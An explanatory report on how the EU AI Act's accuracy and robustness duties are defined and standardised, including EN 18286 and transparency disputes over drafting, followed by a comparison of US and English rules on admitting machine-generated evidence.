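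An authority could use this file to compare the version of the hiring tool in the reports with the version on sale. If the logs record individual decisions, it could calculate the tool's recall itself. It could also look for failed tests, since a provider that tested the tool on ten samples of applicants and advertised the best result would have to file all ten reports. A provider that declared 90% accuracy and no other metric would have to explain in writing why accuracy suits a task in which nine out of ten applicants are unsuitable.

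Annex IV requires test reports to be dated, but it does not list the thresholds as a separate item. The thresholds belong in the description of the risk management system, which needs no date. Unless the provider dates them anyway, an authority may be unable to tell whether they were set before the results came in.

The file also cannot show that the reference answers are right. If the test data labels applicants "suitable" because a past recruiter liked them, a tool can score well by copying that recruiter's prejudices. The provider would most naturally address this when explaining its metrics, but Annex IV does not explicitly require it to justify the labels in its test data.

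The Omnibus notes that, among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, assesses the tool's conformity itself, so an authority may not see the file until something has gone wrong.

### Terms that the Act leaves open

The Act does not define "accuracy". In machine learning it usually means the share of correct predictions, but it can also mean good performance in general. Nolte and colleagues conclude from the phrase "relevant accuracy metrics" that the Act treats accuracy as a goal and leaves the choice of metric to the provider. Schnurr reports that the Commission, when it asked for European standards, defined accuracy even more broadly, as the capability of a system to perform the task for which it was designed. On that definition, speed could be part of the accuracy of a system in a connected car,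 and the tool that rejects everyone would not be accurate.

Both terms in the duty to perform "consistently" throughout the "lifecycle" are unclear. The lifecycle might mean only the years of use, or it might include design and development. Nolte and colleagues point out that another article uses "lifetime" without explaining whether it means the same thing. They suggest that consistency could mean low variance in a metric over time. By that measure, a hiring tool with a recall of 95% one month and 65% the next is less consistent than one that stays at 80%, although their averages are the same. No rule sets how much variance is permitted. Researchers who test AI agents also measure variation between repeated runs of the same task, which monthly averages would not reveal.

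Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 4 as the more specific rule, so that for robustness "appropriate" means as resilient as possible. They add that providers must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may balance robustness against other requirements. This reading seems right, but it makes "as resilient as possible" much less strict than it sounds.

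The boundary between robustness and cybersecurity causes more practical trouble. Article 15 places accidental causes of failure under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity, while the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 places both under cybersecurity. A certificate under the 2019 Act can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. If that certificate also covers accidental faults, the provider may not know whether it helps with the robustness part. The Omnibus added a similar route through the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital elements, but did not resolve the difference in definitions.

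The boundary also affects how strict the duty is. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues think that providers have more control over accidents, which would justify the difference. This is less convincing for the hiring tool, because the provider controls neither a scanner that garbles a CV by accident nor an applicant who garbles one on purpose. The same garbled text could cause the same failure in both cases, but the legal standard would depend on whether someone garbled it deliberately.

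Article 15 applies to whole systems, but much of the technical research concerns models. Nolte and colleagues propose that providers assess each component separately and combine the results. Providers would also need to test the complete system, or they could miss failures like that of the maintenance assistant with the out-of-date procedure.

The rule on feedback loops also has a gap, because it covers only systems that continue to learn. A hiring tool that does not continue to learn can also change the applications it receives, if applicants discover which phrases it scores highly and start to use them. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may still have to address such loops under the general duty in paragraph 1, because the loops can reduce accuracy.

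### How accurate is accurate enough?

Schnurr proposes that, as a general rule, a high-risk system's accuracy is appropriate if it at least matches that of the average person who performs the same task, or that of the non-AI technology in common use if that is higher. Other AI systems would raise the minimum only once their level of accuracy had been established for a reasonable period and was no longer exceptional. A system could fall below the minimum if its provider proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks. Where nobody can measure accuracy properly, the system would have to be accurate enough not to cause risks to its users, and authorities would judge each case separately.

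The rule is workable, and it resembles the British training card's requirement that an AI system be at least as reliable as the people it replaces. But it depends on choosing the right metric first. If human recruiters were right about 89% of the 1,000 applicants, the tool that rejects everyone would be more accurate than they are. An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Human recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one firm wrongly rejects may succeed at the next, but if a hundred firms use the same tool, all of them may reject that applicant.

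Schnurr's treatment of the state of the art is generous to providers. It protects them from having to match every new leader, which would be expensive and could discourage competition. But the field changes within months, so a "reasonable period" could leave the legal minimum well behind what buyers can readily get. Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and two national regulators gave support or input to CERRE's project, although the views in the paper are Schnurr's own.

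Critics of the Act complain that its terms are too vague for providers to know what to do. Schnurr replies that no single metric or threshold could suit medical devices, credit scoring and everything else the Act covers, an argument already made for the military principles. Very specific standards might exclude useful systems, and lenient ones would protect nobody. Schnurr therefore favours a few general principles, with metrics, test sets and, where feasible, thresholds for each field.

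Most of those field-specific standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on the requirements is still to come. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until field-specific standards exist, the provider of a hiring tool chooses the metric, sets the threshold and judges whether the tool meets it.

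### From legal duties to tests

Researchers at institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden have tried to fill part of this gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, December 2025) sorts the Act's duties into 11 requirements and 48 smaller ones, and matches them with 66 ways of checking compliance. Some of these are tests of how a system behaves, and the others are "controls", which are checks on procedures, documents and safeguards.

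For Article 15 they list five tests and two controls. An assessor would find out whether the provider has:

- put the system under extreme loads and given it unusual cases
- watched for changes in the incoming data
- introduced faults deliberately under realistic conditions
- had testers attack the system
- checked that its stated confidence matches its actual success

The controls are backup components and a way to hand over to a person when the system fails. The provider would collect the system's performance results for the technical file and link each one to a requirement, a risk and the intended purpose.

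This gives providers and authorities a shared checklist, which should make files easier to compare. The checklist is weakest on accuracy, where its only test under Article 15 is whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The tool that rejects everyone would pass perfectly if it attached 90% confidence to each rejection, because it would be right 90% of the time. The entry for the technical file calls for performance metrics but sets no pass mark. Buscemi and colleagues describe their list as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

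The paper illustrates it with an ongoing project at the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania to develop software that detects cyberattacks inside connected vehicles. The developers tested early models under heavy simulated traffic and with artificial attacks, and the software refers uncertain detections to a person. Other entries describe work that should happen, such as monitoring for changes when a vehicle's firmware is changed. The example shows how to organise evidence for Article 15, but the paper gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, so the example doesn't show how much evidence would be enough.

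### The delay and systems already on sale

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council delayed them, citing late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They also required the Commission to identify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law already protects people at least as well, and allowed it to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases.

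Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after 2 December without meeting Article 15, unless it significantly changes the design. A provider that retrains the tool must decide whether that counts as such a change. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and to put off redesigns, even ones that would make the tool more accurate. It ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

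## EN 18286: the first European standard cited under the AI Act

EN 18286, "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", is the only harmonised standard for the AI Act so far. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. It supports Article 17, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring it. The standards for Article 15, which covers the accuracy and robustness of the systems themselves, are still unfinished.

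### From request to legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to set essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard. If the Commission approves the standard, it cites it in the Official Journal, and authorities must then presume that products that follow the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers may instead prove compliance in another way.

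CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission first requested standards in 2023, before the AI Act was law, and replaced that request on 23 June 2025 with one based on the Act's final text. According to the Commission, the work covers ten areas, including risk management, logging, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.

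ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, already existed, but the European Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17. In a reply of 12 February 2026 to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that the standard and the Act have fundamentally different aims and definitions of "risk". Management standards usually treat risk as anything that could affect the organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a vendor of hiring software could protect its revenue and reputation while its tool wrongly rejected applicants who never found out.

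JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts for the Act and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work. The measures allow a draft to go straight to publication if it passes the vote at the enquiry stage, according to Longterm Wiki.

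The public enquiry on EN 18286, when any interested party may comment, opened on 30 October 2025, according to *prEN 18286*, a page on the online standards shop iTeh Standards ("prEN" marks a draft). The standard then went to a separate formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October. The citation came 349 days after the enquiry opened.

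### What a provider has to do

EN 18286 applies to any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, control over an AI system's life cycle, documentation, and consistency in development and maintenance. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that a provider must set up a quality management system and keep improving it.

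Article 17 lists what the quality system must cover. The provider must write down its strategy for complying with the Act, including how it handles changes to a system. It must specify which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often. It also needs procedures for managing data and risks, monitoring systems after sale, reporting serious incidents and keeping records, and it must state which managers and staff are responsible for what. Where no harmonised standard covers a requirement, as is currently the case for accuracy, the quality system must include some other means of meeting it.

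For the hiring tool, one such procedure might require staff to measure recall (the share of suitable applicants whom the tool accepts) every quarter on 1,000 recent applications, and to stop sales if it falls below 75%. Another might require a named manager to sign the test report before anyone releases a new version. An auditor could check from records whether staff had followed both procedures. If a retrained version accepted only 65% of suitable applicants, the vendor would have a good chance of finding out before its customers did.

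The signed report ties the test results to the version on sale, and good data procedures make it more likely that the test cases resemble real applicants. But the vendor chose the 75% threshold itself. If it had chosen 40%, its staff could have followed the same procedure and kept equally tidy records. A 40% threshold might well be unlawful, because the risk management rules in Article 9 require a threshold that suits the tool's purpose, but an auditor who checks only whether staff followed the procedure would not discover that.

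### What the presumption covers

A cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they support. In EN 18286, Annex ZA matches them to Article 17. The annex matters because the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission states the same limit in its June 2025 request, where it describes the presumption for Articles 9 to 15. The Commission treats Article 17 the same way, and it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose.

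A presumption of conformity is a considerable legal benefit to the provider, which would otherwise have to show that it complies. The presumption puts the burden on public authorities "to disprove conformity", in the Commission's words.

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool follows EN 18286 in full, and an authority finds that the tool accepts only 10% of suitable applicants who have gaps in their employment. The authority must initially presume that the vendor's quality system satisfies Article 17. It does not have to presume that the tool satisfies Article 15, so the vendor would have to defend the 10% acceptance rate with evidence about the tool itself. The test records that EN 18286 requires the vendor to keep could support either the vendor's case or the authority's.

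Some of the publicity blurs this distinction. CEN-CENELEC writes that the standard "changes everything", and its *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as a stronger safeguard for consumers against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The second claim may be true, because companies with orderly procedures probably catch more faults. But the standard is only a few months old, and there is no track record yet to show whether companies that follow it sell better systems.

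### The unfinished standards on accuracy and robustness

The plan for Article 15 has changed during drafting. JTC 21 is writing a series called EN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". Part 2 was originally titled "Accuracy and robustness". In August 2026 the standards bodies registered a separate Part 4 on accuracy, which presumably leaves Part 2 with robustness. The Commission's list of ten areas also separates the two. Cybersecurity, the remaining subject of Article 15, has its own draft, prEN 18282.

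Other drafts are further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in May. Slovenia's standards body issued national editions of two more drafts in July, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026).

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft submitted for enquiry, May 2026 |
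| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, Slovenian edition of July 2026 |
| EN 18229-2 | Originally accuracy and robustness | Not yet published as a standard |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Registered as a project, August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, Slovenian edition of July 2026 |

Accuracy is therefore the furthest behind, although Article 15 gives providers the least guidance on it. If Part 4 moved at the pace of EN 18286, its public enquiry would have to open by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when Article 15 begins to apply to hiring tools. Skipping the formal vote would save some time. But vendors need to design their tests months before the duty begins, so a standard cited on that day would be of little use to them.

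### Should a standard set numbers?

A quality management standard suits Article 17 because Article 17 requires procedures. Article 15 requires a result, an appropriate level of accuracy, so it is much less obvious that a standard made up of procedures could support it.

One argument for requiring procedures instead of fixed thresholds is that the Act covers a wide range of systems. No single error rate suits both a hiring tool and a medical device, as Schnurr argued in the paper for CERRE. Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. EN 18286 took almost a year to get from public draft to citation, and AI systems change substantially in that time, so a threshold could be too lenient by the time it took effect. A good procedure can require the provider to keep its threshold up to date.

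Another question is who should set minimum performance levels. A minimum recall for hiring tools, for example, determines what share of suitable applicants a tool may wrongly reject. Experts on a technical committee know how to measure that share, but they are not elected to decide how large it may be.

Supporters of thresholds can point to the legal effect of citation. If the standard on accuracy contained only procedures, and the Commission cited it as covering Article 15, a vendor could choose a recall of 60%, document the choice, test against it and be presumed to have appropriate accuracy. A competitor that chose 90% would get the same presumption and have higher costs. The authority would have to prove that 60% was too low without any agreed figure to compare it with. The standard would also do little for employers, because two compliant tools could perform very differently.

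This objection seems decisive against a purely procedural standard for Article 15, but the standard wouldn't necessarily have to set an error rate for every use. It could fix the method of measurement and leave the pass mark to standards for particular fields, or to the legislature. For a hiring tool, the standard could require vendors to report recall and precision as well as accuracy, test each group separately, set thresholds before testing, and use enough cases to support the figures they declare.

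The last of these would be expensive. Suppose a vendor claims a recall of at least 75% for applicants with employment gaps, and its tool accepts 80% of the suitable ones in the test. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the test needs more than 200 suitable applicants with gaps. In the example used for Article 15, only 20 in every 1,000 applicants were both suitable and had gaps, so the vendor would need records from more than 10,000 people and a sound judgement of whether each was suitable. A large recruitment website could manage that but a start-up might not, and small firms could fairly complain if the standard made no allowance for them.

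The Commission assesses draft standards with a checklist, agreed with CEN-CENELEC, that favours measurable requirements. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the maker's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet the last criterion, since the duty behind it falls on the maker. A standard on accuracy can meet it, and if the Commission applies the checklist strictly, a draft that tells vendors only to "define suitable metrics" should fail.

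### Closed meetings and paid documents

The choice between procedures and numbers matters more because outsiders cannot watch the committee make it. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that large companies dominate the drafting, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any who are consultants, and the minutes and working documents.

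The group had already asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, the part of JTC 21 responsible for EN 18286. The Commission answered that its department did not receive them directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for. It later told the Ombudsman that five officials in its AI Office could open the committee's online folders, but that these show only which national body appointed each expert. The standards bodies do not allow working documents to circulate outside their process. Their code of conduct also bars participants from revealing another participant's identity or affiliation without consent when using information from outside the official minutes.

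The Commission responded on balance by citing a survey of JTC 21, begun in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. An independent may be a consultant with undisclosed clients, which was one of the group's concerns, and counting experts doesn't show who writes the text. The results are also on a platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check them.

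The roles that other groups hold gave the Commission better evidence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs Working Group 2, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start. All three receive EU funding for their work on standards. The Commission also reasonably argued that technical standards need people with industrial experience, and that companies are their main users.

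iTeh Standards sells both the drafts and the finished text of EN 18286 as PDFs. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them. By that reasoning, anyone should have been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since 14 October. People who want to influence a standard need to see it while it is still a draft, but the Commission maintains that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

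The law on those documents is less settled than the Commission's reply suggests. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, the Court ruled only on finished and approved standards and took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and with meaningfully reviewing each standard before approval. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's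 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicly called for action. The Commission's reply dates from February, so it answers the Ombudsman's earlier questions, not these suggestions.

Confidential drafting may let experts speak more freely, because their employers' competitors cannot quote them. That could justify keeping individual remarks private, but it is a poor reason to hide which company or client an expert works for, particularly if the committee is to choose error rates.

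### If the standards are late

Article 15 will bind providers with or without a standard. If neither a harmonised standard nor a substitute from the Commission is ready in December 2027, the vendor of the hiring tool will have to defend its own choice of metrics and tests without a presumption of conformity. Providers of biometric systems would also have to pay for an outside assessment, because Article 43 lets them assess their own systems only if they apply one or the other.

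That substitute is a set of "common specifications", which the Commission can write itself under Article 41. It may do so if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have, for example, missed their deadline or delivered a standard that does not adequately address fundamental rights. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they are harder to depart from, because a provider that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

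In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, which would help providers but give them no presumption of conformity. It would reconsider common specifications if it received finished standards and judged them inadequate. This does not cover the case where no finished standard arrives, which is now a serious possibility for the accuracy requirement.

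Common specifications would be quicker to impose, and the Commission is at least answerable to the European Parliament for what it writes. The Commission is confident that its AI Office, with support from its Joint Research Centre, has the expertise to assess standards. But writing a standard is a bigger job than assessing one, and industry might resist numbers it had no part in setting. In October 2026 the Commission also proposed changes to the whole standards system to make it faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These are still proposals, so vendors preparing for December 2027 cannot rely on them.

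## Machine-generated evidence in American and English courts

When a party offers a computer's output as evidence, courts must decide whether that party has to show that the program is reliable or the opponent has to show that it isn't. American federal courts put the burden on the party that offers the output, at least if an expert presents it. English criminal courts start by presuming that the computer was working properly. A similar question arises in EU regulation, where a provider that follows a cited EU standard is presumed to comply unless the authorities prove otherwise.

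The burden of showing reliability matters most where evidence must be reliable to be admitted. In a federal jury trial, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, and the jury decides how much weight to give the evidence admitted. If a party cannot show that its expert's method is reliable, the judge excludes the result and the jury does not hear it.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert witnesses. The party that calls a qualified expert must satisfy the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony:

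- will help the jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- is the product of reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that these conditions hold, not how often the method must be right. A program would therefore not qualify merely because it is right 51% of the time.

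Judges decide whether a method is reliable using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court case. They consider whether the method can be and has been tested, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether specialists in the field generally accept it. The factors are flexible, and the Court set no maximum error rate. It also said that the reliability of scientific evidence depends on its scientific validity. Lawyers therefore use "reliability" to mean something close to what statisticians call validity, so a program that gives the same wrong estimate every time would fail the test.

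### The gap that Rule 707 would close

When an expert relies on a program, the judge examines the program as part of the expert's method. But a party can also offer the program's output with a written certificate, or through a witness who ran the program but does not know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button". Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that witness.

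The party would still have to authenticate the match. Rule 901(b)(9) allows it to do so with evidence that the process "produces an accurate result", but that evidence only has to be strong enough that a reasonable person could believe it, which is a much lower standard than Rule 702's.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began studying AI in October 2023, according to the law review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. In August 2025 it published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). It would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments".

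### Arguments over the proposal

The agenda for the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is literally machine-generated. The exemption also drew criticism, including from trial lawyers in the American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026). The rule's text did not define "simple".

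Other critics thought the rule unnecessary. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department also considered Rule 702 sufficient and told the committee that the new rule would serve little purpose.

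This argument is weaker than it looks. If Rule 702 already applied to a printout offered without an expert, Rule 707 would mostly confirm existing law, and its main drawbacks would be confusion and extra hearings. If Rule 702 does not apply, there is a gap in the rules. The committee considers it unclear whether Rule 702 applies, which is a reason to settle the question in a new rule. The Justice Department also has an interest in the outcome, since its prosecutors would have to meet the new requirements in criminal cases.

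Another worry was that a rule on AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to offer such evidence, an objection the Washington Legal Foundation made in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026). Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". The committee wrote in its draft notes that the rule is not meant to encourage the practice, though a note may not stop a party from trying to save the cost of an expert.

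Commenters also disagreed about timing. A few said there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In testimony for the January hearing, one witness wanted standards written for machines instead of ones borrowed from the rules for human experts (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). But the same program could then face one test when an expert presents its output and another when no expert does.

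### The redraft and the October conference

The committee rewrote the rule in response. The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, requires reasonable notice to the other side, and sets out the four conditions of Rule 702 in full. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

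The draft note suggests that judges consider whether the training data represents the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. An expert could overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and that validation studies found a low error rate, though the note does not specify how low.

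On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. A revised version would need another round of public comment, and the committee wanted technology experts and lawyers to examine the draft first and help decide whether the rule was needed at all. It scheduled a conference for this on 15 October 2026, to be held in Boston (PolicyRisk, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* gives the same two purposes for the conference.

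The outcome of the conference does not appear to have been published by early December. The committee's report on its previous autumn meeting was dated 1 December and went to its parent committee in January, so a report on this one may follow soon. Enthusiasm for the project seems limited, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it.

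Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect, even if the committee went ahead. Judges will therefore continue to decide case by case. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, has no plans for standing orders on AI.

### The English presumption and the Horizon cases

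Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to put the burden on the party offering computer evidence in English criminal cases. That party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to believe that improper use of the computer had made a document inaccurate. It also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault could not have affected the document.

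In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement. It thought the test was hard to satisfy for complex systems, and that most computer errors were easy to detect or came from wrong data entry. Parliament agreed, and from 2000 the courts presumed that computers were working correctly, as they already did for devices such as traffic lights. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarizes this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a party shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the side relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

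The best-known failures under this presumption involved Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office and that used no AI. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold, and reported a shortfall when a branch held less. The Post Office itself prosecuted sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, for offences such as theft and false accounting. Faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people.

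A sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall needed evidence that Horizon might be at fault, but could see only their own branch's transactions. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known errors. Without those records, many defendants could offer little more than their own word that they had not taken the money, and some pleaded guilty.

Both the presumption and the Post Office's conduct contributed to the convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in *Hamilton v Post Office* in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. Full disclosure would have given defendants a fair chance of rebutting the presumption, but the rule protected them only if their prosecutor handed over evidence against its own system.

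The redrafted American rule might not cover a system like Horizon. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a program that adds up transactions arguably does none of these. The original wording, "machine-generated evidence", would have fitted Horizon better. In November 2025 the committee had rejected a narrower focus on machine learning because it wanted the rule to cover other sophisticated computer systems.

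### Attempts to change the English rule

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly. It proposed that any reform should cover material generated by software, including accounting programs and AI, but not material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, video and breathalyser readouts.

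That boundary is sensible for text messages, because a return to section 69 could force prosecutors to prove that every phone in a fraud case was working properly. It is harder to justify for breathalysers, which calculate a result from a measurement. The ministry was concerned about how reform would affect the courts and mentioned the high volume of driving prosecutions, so it may have excluded breathalysers more for convenience than on principle.

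Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the bill in February 2026. The amendment would have removed the presumption for criminal evidence and required prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable. Lord Arbuthnot supported it in the same debate, arguing that evidence from a computer is hearsay. The American committee chose a reliability test instead of treating such evidence as hearsay, because courts deal with hearsay by having the original speaker cross-examined, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

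A minister, Lord Stockwood, then said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. No reform appears to have followed. By September 2026 the government that had asked for responses was no longer in office, and the ministry's page still had only a promise of a summary of them "in due course".

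### A speed estimate in both systems

Suppose prosecutors charge a driver after a fatal crash at night in heavy rain. A program that estimates speed from security camera footage puts the car at 52 miles per hour, where the limit was 30. The developer tested the program on 400 daytime clips, and 95% of its estimates were within 5 miles per hour of the true speed, but nobody has tested it on footage shot at night.

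If the crash happened in an American national park, the case could go to a federal court. Prosecutors who called an engineer to present the estimate would have to satisfy Rule 702. The daytime tests would only weakly support the estimate, because rain and headlights could make the program less accurate. The engineer would need tests on similar night footage, or a good reason to think the conditions made no difference.

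The evidence required would also depend on the claim. If new tests showed that the program was almost never wrong by more than 15 miles per hour at night, the estimate could support the claim that the driver was speeding, but not that the car was travelling at 52 miles per hour.

Prosecutors might instead call the police officer who uploaded the clip. The defence would argue that Rule 702 still applied, and the prosecution would answer that no expert was testifying. If the judge agreed with the prosecution, the daytime results might be enough to authenticate the estimate under Rule 901(b)(9), although the defence could still object on other grounds. Under the redrafted Rule 707, calling the officer would not avoid the reliability requirements. Prosecutors would have to give notice, ordinarily provide an expert, and meet the same four conditions.

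In England, the court would presume that the program was working properly unless the defence could point to some sign that it might not have been, such as a developer's record of it mistaking reflections on a wet road for headlights. Prosecutors would then have to prove that it had worked correctly. The defence would have to seek disclosure or pay its own expert to find such a record.

The presumption doesn't establish that an estimate is accurate, because a program can run exactly as its developer intended and still give poor estimates at night. English judges can exclude expert opinion that lacks a sufficiently reliable scientific basis, and under their practice directions they should consider the method's validity and margin of uncertainty. A good defence lawyer would therefore argue that the speed estimate is expert opinion and challenge the method. This argument is especially important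 for AI, because a program that has learned from examples can be wrong about a clip without any identifiable fault. With accounting software, by contrast, the correct answer follows from the rules, so a wrong balance is a malfunction.

Under Rule 702, the missing night tests count against the prosecution, which has to prove that the method is reliable, but under the English presumption they may count against the driver, who has no test results to show that anything went wrong.

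A burden of proof can therefore require reliability without setting an error rate. Prosecutors who want to use the program have a reason to pay for night tests or press the developer for them, and they are usually better placed to do so than the driver. However, two judges could disagree about the same tests, and experts are expensive. Defendants who offer their own AI evidence bear the same burden, so a driver with a rival program that estimated 28 miles per hour would also need an expert.

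### Lawyers' duties and unmeasured error rates

Lawyers who use AI to write court documents also lack test results. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, July 2026) analysed ten sets of rules, guidance and training materials on the use of AI in New York's courts. Under a model rule that judges there have been able to adopt since June, anyone who files a document must understand the "capabilities and limitations" of the AI they used, review the document carefully and make sure that it contains no invented cases.

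Williams found that these materials repeatedly call for evidence that does not exist. Training for lawyers advises them to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, and a guide for legal aid organisations suggests that they track error rates themselves. Yet the state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. The courts have ruled out general-purpose AI tools for legal research by their own staff. Approval of any other tool means only that it is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task.

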